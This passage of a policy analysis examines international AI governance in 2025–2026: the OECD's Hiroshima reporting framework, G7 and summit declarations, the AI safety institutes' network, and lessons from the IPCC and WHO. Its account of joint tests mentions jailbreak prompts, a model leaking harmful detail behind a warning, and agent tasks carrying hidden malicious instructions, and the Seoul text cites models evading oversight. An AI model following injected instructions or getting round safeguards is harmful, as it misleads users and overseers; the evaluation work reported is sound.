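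The September paper cannot have analysed all 25 reports, because five of them did not yet exist, but the OECD's current introduction to the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, states that it did.

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in May 2026 and set a deadline of 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. At the launch, it said more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the questionnaire. It published 31 reports on 2 October and another four in November. By 30 November the list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, because 16 of the original 25 reported again.

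In May the OECD named roughly 55 organisations that had pledged to report. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list, though others, including Anthropic, had reported without being named among the pledges. Some of the missing reports may still arrive, since the OECD accepts them at any time.

Nine of the original 25 organisations have not filed again. By the end of November, their reports were all more than a year old but still on the public list. The OECD may be treating that list as an archive, separate from the brand page. If not, it has chosen not to use the only ground for removal that it could establish just by checking a date.

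### Which frontier developers have reported

The four American companies that reported in April 2025 all seem to have filed again, though only three are certain. The OECD's list doesn't name one American organisation that reported in October 2026. That organisation is probably Google, the fourth company, because the list also omits the name from the entry for Google's 2025 report.

| Developer | First report | New report by 30 November 2026 |
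|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 15 April 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | Yes |
| Google | 18 April 2025 | Probably |
| Amazon | 31 October 2025 | No, despite a pledge |
| Cohere (Canada) | 2 October 2026 | Not yet due |
| Mistral AI (France) | None, despite a pledge | No |
| Meta | None | No |
| xAI | None | No |

Companies that already publish a lot about safety have taken part most readily, as one would expect in a voluntary scheme. Reporting takes them little extra work and may improve their reputation, while a developer with weaker practices can avoid comparison by staying away. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework's design, fewer than half had reported by January 2026, according to Bogen and colleagues. They suggest that governments and large customers could take good reports into account when they buy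 AI systems. That would give Meta and xAI a commercial reason to take part, which they seem to lack now.

Participation also varies by country. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the revised questionnaire. This suggests that a government can get companies to take part if it makes an effort, although Mistral, France's best-known developer, did not. Britain and Italy are the only G7 countries with no organisation on the list, even though Italy commissioned the framework during its presidency.

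### What the first reports showed

The OECD published Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. A summary on the OECD's blog, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, gives ten findings. Larger technology firms pay more attention to societal risks and have more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of the most capable models have made "if-then" commitments of the kind the Safety Report describes. Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but only some larger firms are trying out technical tools such as watermarks.

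Several participants also reported an unexpected benefit. To fill in the questionnaire, their technical, legal and executive staff had to talk to one another and settle who was responsible for what. This is probably the best evidence that the framework affects how companies behave, as well as what they publish. However, the companies reported it themselves, and a clearer division of responsibilities does not amount to a stricter safety policy. The benefit may be greatest for smaller organisations, whose procedures are less mature.

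The OECD drew bolder conclusions than the reports can support. In a press release, the OECD (2025) announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The analysis shows only that the developers say they are taking such steps. The blog also concludes that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception", but 20 volunteers cannot establish a norm for an industry, particularly when they do not include two of the main American developers.

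The blog acknowledges that comparability is "sometimes limited" because such different organisations took part. Bogen and colleagues looked at 24 reports and found that they differed widely, with lengths from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took some other approach. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. A customer comparing how two companies handle the same risk would often find a general policy in one report and a description of one product in the other.

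They also found few figures. Companies described red-team programmes without giving error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. This was partly because many of the questions take the form "Does your organization...?", which a company can answer with a yes. Bogen and colleagues noticed that the companies under the most public scrutiny, which easily had the resources to give detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail than others and referred readers to their own documents. This is a more serious flaw than thin answers from a small consultancy, because the framework is supposed to inform people about advanced AI.

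Ranking the reports would be one way to press companies to improve weak ones. The participants strongly objected, arguing that a ranking would punish honesty and discourage companies from joining. They have a point, because a company that admits to a problem could score lower than one that hides it. But companies with something to hide would object just as strongly. Bogen and colleagues propose milder remedies, including a minimum level of detail for some answers, more quantitative measures, and a statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. The last would help most, since readers currently cannot tell which claims have been tested.

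### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. The new questionnaire is simpler and more structured, and is designed particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions that apply to it. The OECD tested the questionnaire with organisations from seven countries, added material on AI agents, and linked the form to its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (OECD, 2026).

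These changes respond to complaints about the first version. TELUS Digital had marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, and companies that build products on other firms' models struggled with questions about training data they had never seen. Separating the roles should also make it easier to compare one model developer's report with another's. However, the OECD did not adopt the suggestion of outside checks, and its disclaimer still makes the reporting organisation solely responsible for accuracy.

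On a hopeful view, version 2.0 extends the framework to places where AI affects people directly. A model can pass its developer's tests and still do harm when another company uses it badly. First-time reporters in 2026 include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. Reports from businesses like these are relevant to everyday uses of AI, such as recruitment, which the EU's postponed rules cover and the 2026 Safety Report largely leaves out. Deployers that have to describe how they manage risks may also demand better information from the developers who supply them.

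A sceptic would reply that the OECD has increased the number of reports by recruiting organisations that pose little danger. In April 2025, four of the 19 reports came from leading American frontier developers. Those companies account for at most four of the 35 reports from 2026, and Meta and xAI are still missing. Governments have already treated the rising total as progress. In their declaration of 29 May, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) cited "significantly broader private sector engagement" as a sign of their commitment to trustworthy AI, but did not mention which companies had stayed out.

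On frontier risks, the sceptical view is closer to the truth, but it overstates what the framework lost. Version 2.0 did not free frontier developers from any obligation, because the first version had never required them to report or to publish test results. Reporting by small businesses does not make it easier for Meta to refuse to report. The OECD did miss an opportunity, however. It was rewriting the questions for model developers anyway, a few months after Bogen and colleagues had recommended more figures and clearer information about audits. It concentrated instead on making the form easier to complete, which helps a company with ten employees a great deal but makes hardly any difference to Google.

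A frontier developer's report also adds less than it did, now that California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI require similar disclosures by law.

### No mention at Évian

The G7 ministers commended the revised framework the day after its launch and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform". Less than three weeks later, from 15 to 17 June, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine documents. Tanner and colleagues report that none of the leaders' texts referred to the Hiroshima process.

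The G7 leaders did not use the reporting framework, their existing transparency scheme for AI, in at least two documents where it would have fit, although G7 ministers had just praised it. In the *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the leaders responded to the rapid progress of frontier models by asking finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. In a call for a safer internet for minors, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they described transparency and accountability as essential and asked for common standards for assessing AI models.

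The omission may reflect the format of the Evian summit more than any objection to the framework. The leaders issued no general communiqué, which is where they would normally welcome the ministers' work. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counts 172 commitments on subjects from critical minerals to Ebola, but few on AI itself. Some observers he cites thought the other leaders had chosen narrow topics to suit Trump. There is no public evidence that the United States had a reference to the framework removed.

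The leaders still missed a good opportunity to publicly ask Meta and Mistral to report. France had invited executives from both companies to a working lunch, along with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Those four companies had reported in 2025, Google DeepMind through its parent company, but Meta and Mistral had not. A leader may have asked them about it over lunch, but a public request from seven heads of government would have been harder to ignore than an invitation from the OECD.

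The Hiroshima code aims at "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but the ministers' declaration refers to "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" and puts the framework under the heading "Promoting Secure AI". Britain and the United States had already removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. The G7 has not explained its choice of words, which had no visible effect on the questionnaire, but the change suggests that diplomats now find it easier to agree on security than on safety.

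### Less exposed to Washington than the UN bodies

The framework has kept some American support. G7 ministers recognised its role in their 2025 declaration, almost a year into Trump's term, and praised it again in May 2026. Its standing contrasted clearly with the UN's during the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. The OECD and Japan's communications ministry held an event about the framework there on 17 February, with Microsoft and Infosys as co-hosts, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in Delhi three days later.

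The main reason is probably that the framework fits the voluntary approach that Strickland defended in Geneva, since companies can choose not to answer the questionnaire and nobody checks the answers of those that do. The administration's other complaints about the UN do not apply either. China and Russia are not in the G7, and the OECD was not among the 66 organisations that Trump ordered the United States to leave.

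The framework also has a committed sponsor in Japan, which launched the process and has kept promoting it since its G7 presidency ended. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries and one region in the Hiroshima Friends Group, made up of governments that support the process, and 27 companies and international organisations in a related partners' community. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) mentions an action plan from March 2026 and the expansion of the Friends Group to more developing countries. Eight of the 35 reports from 2026 came from organisations in Japan. If the United States lost interest, Japan and the OECD could keep the scheme running, and most of the organisations that now report could continue to do so.

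The American frontier developers are the exception, because they depend on their government for contracts, export permission and goodwill. To deprive the framework of its most important reports, the administration would only have to let these companies know that it disliked the reports, though it has given no public sign of this so far. The United States is also a member of the OECD and will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, when it can decide how much attention the Hiroshima process gets. Leaving the process off the agenda would do the framework less harm than a vote at the UN, but it would make it easier for Amazon to leave its pledge unfulfilled and for Meta and xAI to continue not taking part.

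## The AI summits and the network of national safety institutes

Governments started the AI summits and the network of safety institutes because they were worried about frontier AI. Both have continued through the national retreats, and the US government still takes part in them. But by February 2026 the summits were mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the network's members had removed "safety" from its name.

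### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed at Bletchley Park that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, along with the difficulty of keeping advanced models under human control. The governments resolved to identify shared risks, build policies in response, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. These commitments were unenforceable, and each government could adapt them to its own laws and circumstances.

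The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific text of the series. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second. China signed neither. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces both texts. The ministers said severe risks could come from models that meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

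The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to propose them. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories praise the two earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The signatories also produced some practical results on other subjects: a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. These are more tangible than most of what Bletchley produced, but none deals with severe risks.

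The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris, signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than most people had expected, and counted 88 countries and organisations as signatories. More joined later, and the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel.

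The New Delhi text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "governance", and "voluntary" appears ten times. In the paragraph on secure and trusted AI, governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may use.

| Summit | Signatories | Severe risks in the text | What governments undertook |
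|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control | To build shared evidence and policies, support research and meet again |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade oversight | To seek risk thresholds and develop proposals before Paris |
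| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | To continue work on information integrity and transparency |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | Nothing specific; they noted or recognised voluntary initiatives |

### Whether the hosts traded content for signatures

The number of signatories roughly tripled while the passages on severe risks disappeared. Dropping those passages explains only part of the increase. The Bletchley total is a list of the countries present, and the British had kept the meeting small, so some of the later growth reflects longer guest lists. Strong language also did not prevent rivals from signing the same text in 2023, when the United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic".

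The American signature at New Delhi fits the idea of a trade much better. The United States endorsed the declaration a day after Kratsios had rejected global governance there, and he would have found little to object to in the text. The declaration mentions neither the UN panel nor the Dialogue, both of which the Paris statement had supported, and it refers to "respecting national sovereignty". Paraguay, which had voted with the United States against the panel's members, also signed. Who asked for which omissions isn't public, so the Indian drafters may simply have written the text they wanted.

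Britain's signature is harder to explain. It had complained about how the Paris statement handled global governance and national security, and the New Delhi Declaration is even vaguer on both. Britain evidently did not treat that complaint as a rule about what it would sign. Perhaps it no longer expected the summits to deal with such questions, or did not want to stay out once the Americans were in.

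The hosts had a good case for shifting the focus to wider access to AI. In a speech at the Paris summit, published by the UN, Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" and said that most developing countries were being left "out in the cold". India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented wider access as the main achievement of the New Delhi summit. In The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), he says that everyone had accepted the idea of "democratising" AI resources so that the technology could reach all of society. A government with few computers and no AI industry gains little from a meeting about thresholds for frontier models, and a summit that ignored such governments would have a weak claim to represent the world.

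But the Indian drafters could have kept a sentence or two on safety from Seoul without giving up anything on access. The Bletchley Declaration already covered the digital divide and help for developing countries, and the leaders at Seoul treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The Indian declaration also does little for access. Its main instrument, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, is voluntary and non-binding, and no signatory promised computing power or money. Fortune reported that some people who had hoped for a real shift in AI governance left with mixed feelings.

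Companies also made commitments at the summits, and the names changed in the same direction, from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul to the Frontier AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that the New Delhi commitments are also voluntary.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the second UN Dialogue. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (La Télé, *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026)), and its two priorities are AI as a driver of progress and the reliable, responsible development and use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is responsible for carrying out both. The Swiss government expects to spend about 6 million francs on the main event and says sponsors will not influence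 the agenda. The second priority could cover severe risks, but Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, has so far stressed other dangers. In July he spoke to the first Dialogue on behalf of about 40 countries about arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 (Swissinfo (2026)).

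### How the network of institutes began

The network also came out of the Seoul summit. In a Statement of Intent attached to their declaration, the leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. They wanted the institutes to share information about models, monitor incidents and build evaluations together. Italy and Germany signed the statement but did not become members. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the US government confirmed Kenya as the last founding member in September 2024. The other nine were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership has not changed since.

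The institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as the network's first chair. They planned to work on AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) hoped to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In a fact sheet, NIST (2024) announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, a joint statement on risk assessment and the results of a first joint test. Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the meeting, so US policy was about to change.

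### One test, ten languages

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, the second test covered languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and the third covered AI agents that July. The organisers of the language test wanted to find out whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English will also refuse it in, say, Korean or Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members, not including the American institute, carried it out under Singapore's leadership.

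The testers took 699 English prompts from three public datasets. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though for some languages only in part. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, which native speakers checked. Singapore's institute then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

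A third model assessed whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then judged the answers themselves, and their verdict overrode the model's when the two differed. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on a slightly different computing setup to see whether that affected the results.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were mostly a little weaker in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in other languages.

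The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. The disagreements most often arose when the model began its answer with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model suggested consulting a professional but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

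Singapore based the test's results on a single run per language, and most languages had few reviewers. Some prompts made little sense outside the country they came from. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, found that one prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work under Canadian law because the copyright had expired there. Vij and colleagues therefore advise future testers to adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, to try several judge models and instructions, and to repeat every run.

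These lessons are more useful than the scores, which are weak evidence about the risks at the frontier because neither model was the most capable of its day. Automated judges make testing much cheaper, and any institute that relies on one now has evidence of where the judge is likely to go wrong. The test also supports part of the case made by the hosts in Paris and New Delhi, because people who use AI in languages other than English may get weaker protection as well as poorer service.

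### Agents, and who ran the models

The third test was harder for both the models and the testers. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent. Others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction or a risk of leaking private information. The better model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate its tools, so not every failure involved harm. Automated judges disagreed with people more often than in the language test. In one language, one of the two judges did so in 41% of cases.

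The British institute led a separate strand on cybersecurity, whose results were mostly useful to other testers. For example, giving a model more than about a million tokens (the units of text it processes) hardly improved its success, and ten attempts at each task gave little more certainty than five. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran these evaluations.

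The American institute did not take part in the third test, which was published a month after Lutnick changed the institute's remit. The cybersecurity strand still used software that the American institute had written. Technical work can outlast political support in this way because other institutes can keep using code once it has been published.

The members do not contribute equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in all three tests and found that the institutes that took the lead also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, including phishing and impersonation, and checked answers in Kiswahili. But there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the tests, so national wealth alone does not explain the difference. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether either country had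 wanted a larger role.

The arrangement makes the network more vulnerable than its ten members suggest. The third test went ahead without the United States because Singapore and Britain could lead it. If one of those two pulled back, a member that had only translated prompts and reviewed answers might struggle to take over. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. That would also make the network less dependent on any one country, though it would cost more and probably take longer.

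### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the change reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed the change in a wider trend. Whether that trend is a retreat is open to dispute, just as it is for the national institutes.

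The old name had already become awkward because the British and American members were no longer called safety institutes. A network of national agencies changes whenever its members do. The United States could change its own part in the network by giving one office new instructions, without a vote by any other country, whereas it would need a majority in the General Assembly to change what the UN panel does.

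NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reflects the new instructions. The American institute's work in the network is now meant to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The other nine members have not adopted these aims, but the network's work has to be acceptable to an institute with this remit if the United States is to remain an active member.

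The American institute hosted the network's San Diego meeting, and NIST published a notice saying it was pleased that the members' preliminary agreement reflected much of its own work. The day before, the US government had attacked the UN panel as an overreach. It probably finds the network easier to accept than the panel because the members are technical offices from ten friendly governments, not including China, and they discuss how to measure AI rather than how to regulate it.

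### What the network produced in 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, check for errors, and state how uncertain their results are. Evaluators should also test in different languages and cultures, which was the subject of the 2025 language test. These practices apply whether the institutes call their work safety or measurement.

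The new emphasis is more visible in the members' failure to settle whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning explanations of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. In November 2024 the same ten members had issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. The hesitation has a technical reason, since some evaluations only measure performance on public benchmarks. But an institute that measures a capability without asking what harm it could do is no longer quite doing the job the Seoul leaders wanted a network to do.

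The members met again in Seoul in July, alongside another research conference, and completed their first guidance document. NAAIMES (2026), as the network now abbreviates its name, wrote it for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It builds on a NIST publication, so it again draws on the American institute's work. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which no person scores the individual answers, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the main topics, which are choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and running and recording the tests, but do not include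 what result should stop a company from releasing a model.

Individual members took on some of the questions left over from February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, not just the models inside them, and France's wrote about what to test first when money and time are short. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as datasets on chemical and biological weapons. This division of labour suits a network without a large central staff and lets each institute follow its own interests without waiting for the other nine.

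Joint testing has slowed. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no exercise by the whole network after the one in July 2025. But the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, two members that still have "safety" in their names, have continued the same line of work. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they report on agents that handled information during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. They chose the subject because the agents in the third joint test had sometimes mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was trying to steal it.

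## What happened to international bodies in other fields when a major state pulled back

The AI bodies are too few and too young for their own record to show how such institutions fare when a powerful state turns against them, but other fields have a longer record. States have founded, left and abandoned hundreds of international organisations since 1815, and political scientists have compiled data on what became of them. The United States has also recently withdrawn from the IPCC and the World Health Organization (WHO), which resemble the AI bodies in some respects. The WHO relies on its members for data about disease.

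### How organisations die or go idle

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) no longer existed by 2015. About a fifth of these closed within ten years of their founding, and about half within twenty. Closures clustered around wars and other upheavals. Organisations with worldwide membership outlasted regional ones, and technical or scientific organisations closed less often than other kinds. When a technical body closed, states often set up a new one to do similar work.

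The AI bodies' youth therefore counts against them, but their scientific task counts in their favour, as does near-universal membership at the UN. Size also helps, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022) identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815.

An organisation can also stay open but achieve little. Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She counted one as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive. For the rest, she used a model that predicts trade between countries from their size, distance and shared language. If an organisation still met but its members traded less than predicted, she called it a "zombie". About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

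Trade is a rough measure of an organisation's work because members may trade little for reasons its secretariat can't change. The percentages also may not apply to bodies that write reports. Gray's explanation is more useful here. She found that organisations stayed alive when they could attract good staff and those staff could act without constant political direction. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, struggled to fill senior posts as conditions worsened in Georgetown, Guyana, where it has its headquarters. By this explanation, the UN panel's independence from governments is a strength, but its reliance on staff from other UN bodies is a weakness.

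An organisation that produces little can still become useful later, however. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), Gray describes the organisation that the United States created in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid in Europe. By the late 1950s the aid had run out. Members went on meeting but produced little, and their talks on a European free trade area failed. In 1961 they turned the organisation into the OECD, which now runs the Hiroshima framework. A Dialogue that produces only summaries might likewise give governments a ready-made forum if American policy changes, though until then it would do nothing to offset a retreat.

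### Withdrawal seldom kills

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals by states between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. It argues that leaving is usually a last attempt to bargain for change. States that leave have typically drifted away from the other members' views, and about half of them come back. The United States announced its departure from UNESCO in 1983, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

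In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and estimated how a withdrawal in one year changed the risk of death in the next. Of these organisations, 136 (about 26%) died, which is lower than the 39% figure because the study did not count mergers and replacements as deaths. A withdrawal had no detectable effect on average, even when several states left at once. But the exit of a founding member raised the risk about fivefold, with a wide margin of error (roughly 1.4 to 20 times).

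Surprisingly, organisations seemed less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The United States quit 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. None of them died, and it later rejoined six. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining members respond by reforming the organisation or working together more closely. But their estimate of the effect is so extreme that probably no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit, so it is poor evidence about slow decline. Of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member, five eventually died.

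The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) shows how long the damage can take to appear. When the United States left in late 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that it cut staff and reorganised, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and that Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and they list eight more states that followed by 2017, including Denmark. UNIDO still exists, so it is counted as a survivor in the statistics.

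These studies cover formal organisations with a secretariat and at least three member states. The OECD qualifies, but the Safety Report, the UN panel, the Dialogue and the network of safety institutes do not. No treaty protects any of these four, so the survival rates probably overstate their chances of surviving. The finding about founders is most worrying for the network, because the United States helped to found it.

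### The IPCC: a small bill and a long argument

The IPCC is the closest parallel to the UN panel. Its authors are unpaid, and governments support it mainly through voluntary contributions. The United States usually gave about $2 million a year but stopped paying in 2017, during Trump's first term. President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that Europe would cover the gap, and Britain said it would double its contribution. American scientists kept writing for the IPCC, which published its report on 1.5°C of warming on schedule in October 2018.

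The second retreat went further. In February 2025 the United States sent no delegation to an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China. NASA also cancelled the contract for staff supporting one of the three working groups, whose American co-chair was NASA's chief scientist. A group of American universities then formed an alliance to nominate authors, which the federal government would normally have done. The IPCC included Americans among the authors it chose that August. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

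So the scientists found a way around their government, but money has been harder to secure than in 2017. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports an open letter in which IPCC authors warned of a funding shortage and problems with the timetable. Governments did not agree on a 2027 budget until 4 December 2026, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), and even then they agreed on only part of it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the IPCC as having narrowly avoided a financial "precipice".

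The timetable dispute concerns the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment, on the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways to limit it. Some governments want all three in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others say this would leave less than three years for the work and make the science follow a political calendar. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four, described in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). The fastest would finish in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. Under all four, only the first report would appear before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028.

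The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, and governments put off the question again in December, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. The dispute began in January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office, so his administration did not start it. The remaining members have not united in the way von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe. In October they left both the budget and the timetable unresolved, and a quarrel about dates nearly interrupted the work altogether.

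The UN panel is safe from that danger because no plenary of governments has to approve its schedule. The Dialogue is exposed to it, since its 2027 co-chairs have to find "common understandings" among states that disagree about much more than dates, and American absence would not by itself make this easy. Gray's 2026 paper argues that extra money can help an organisation that lacks capacity but cannot resolve a disagreement among its members.

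### The WHO: a large bill and fewer people

The WHO had much more to lose, because the United States had supplied about 18% of its money. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. In May 2025, members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% below the $5.3 billion first proposed, and agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%. By that November, the WHO expected to lose more than 2,000 posts, nearly a quarter of its workforce, by the middle of 2026. The American exit was the largest cause of the cuts, but several European governments were also reducing aid at the time.

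The losses also fell unevenly around the 18% average. The WHO's measles and rubella network links more than 700 laboratories, and the United States had paid for all of its central costs, about $8 million a year. In March 2025 the WHO warned that the network faced imminent shutdown. The sum was tiny compared with the total budget, but no second donor was in place. The Safety Report is vulnerable in the same way because Britain is its only known funder.

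Some technical cooperation continued after the political break. Twice a year the WHO recommends which influenza strains vaccines should target, using samples and analysis from several specialist centres, including one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In late January 2025 the CDC told its staff to stop working with the WHO, but a month later its scientists joined the strain meeting by video, and the WHO issued its recommendation on time. American vaccine makers needed the recommendation too, which probably explains the exception. The American safety institute may have stayed in the network of institutes for a similar reason, since American companies also benefit from shared measurement methods.

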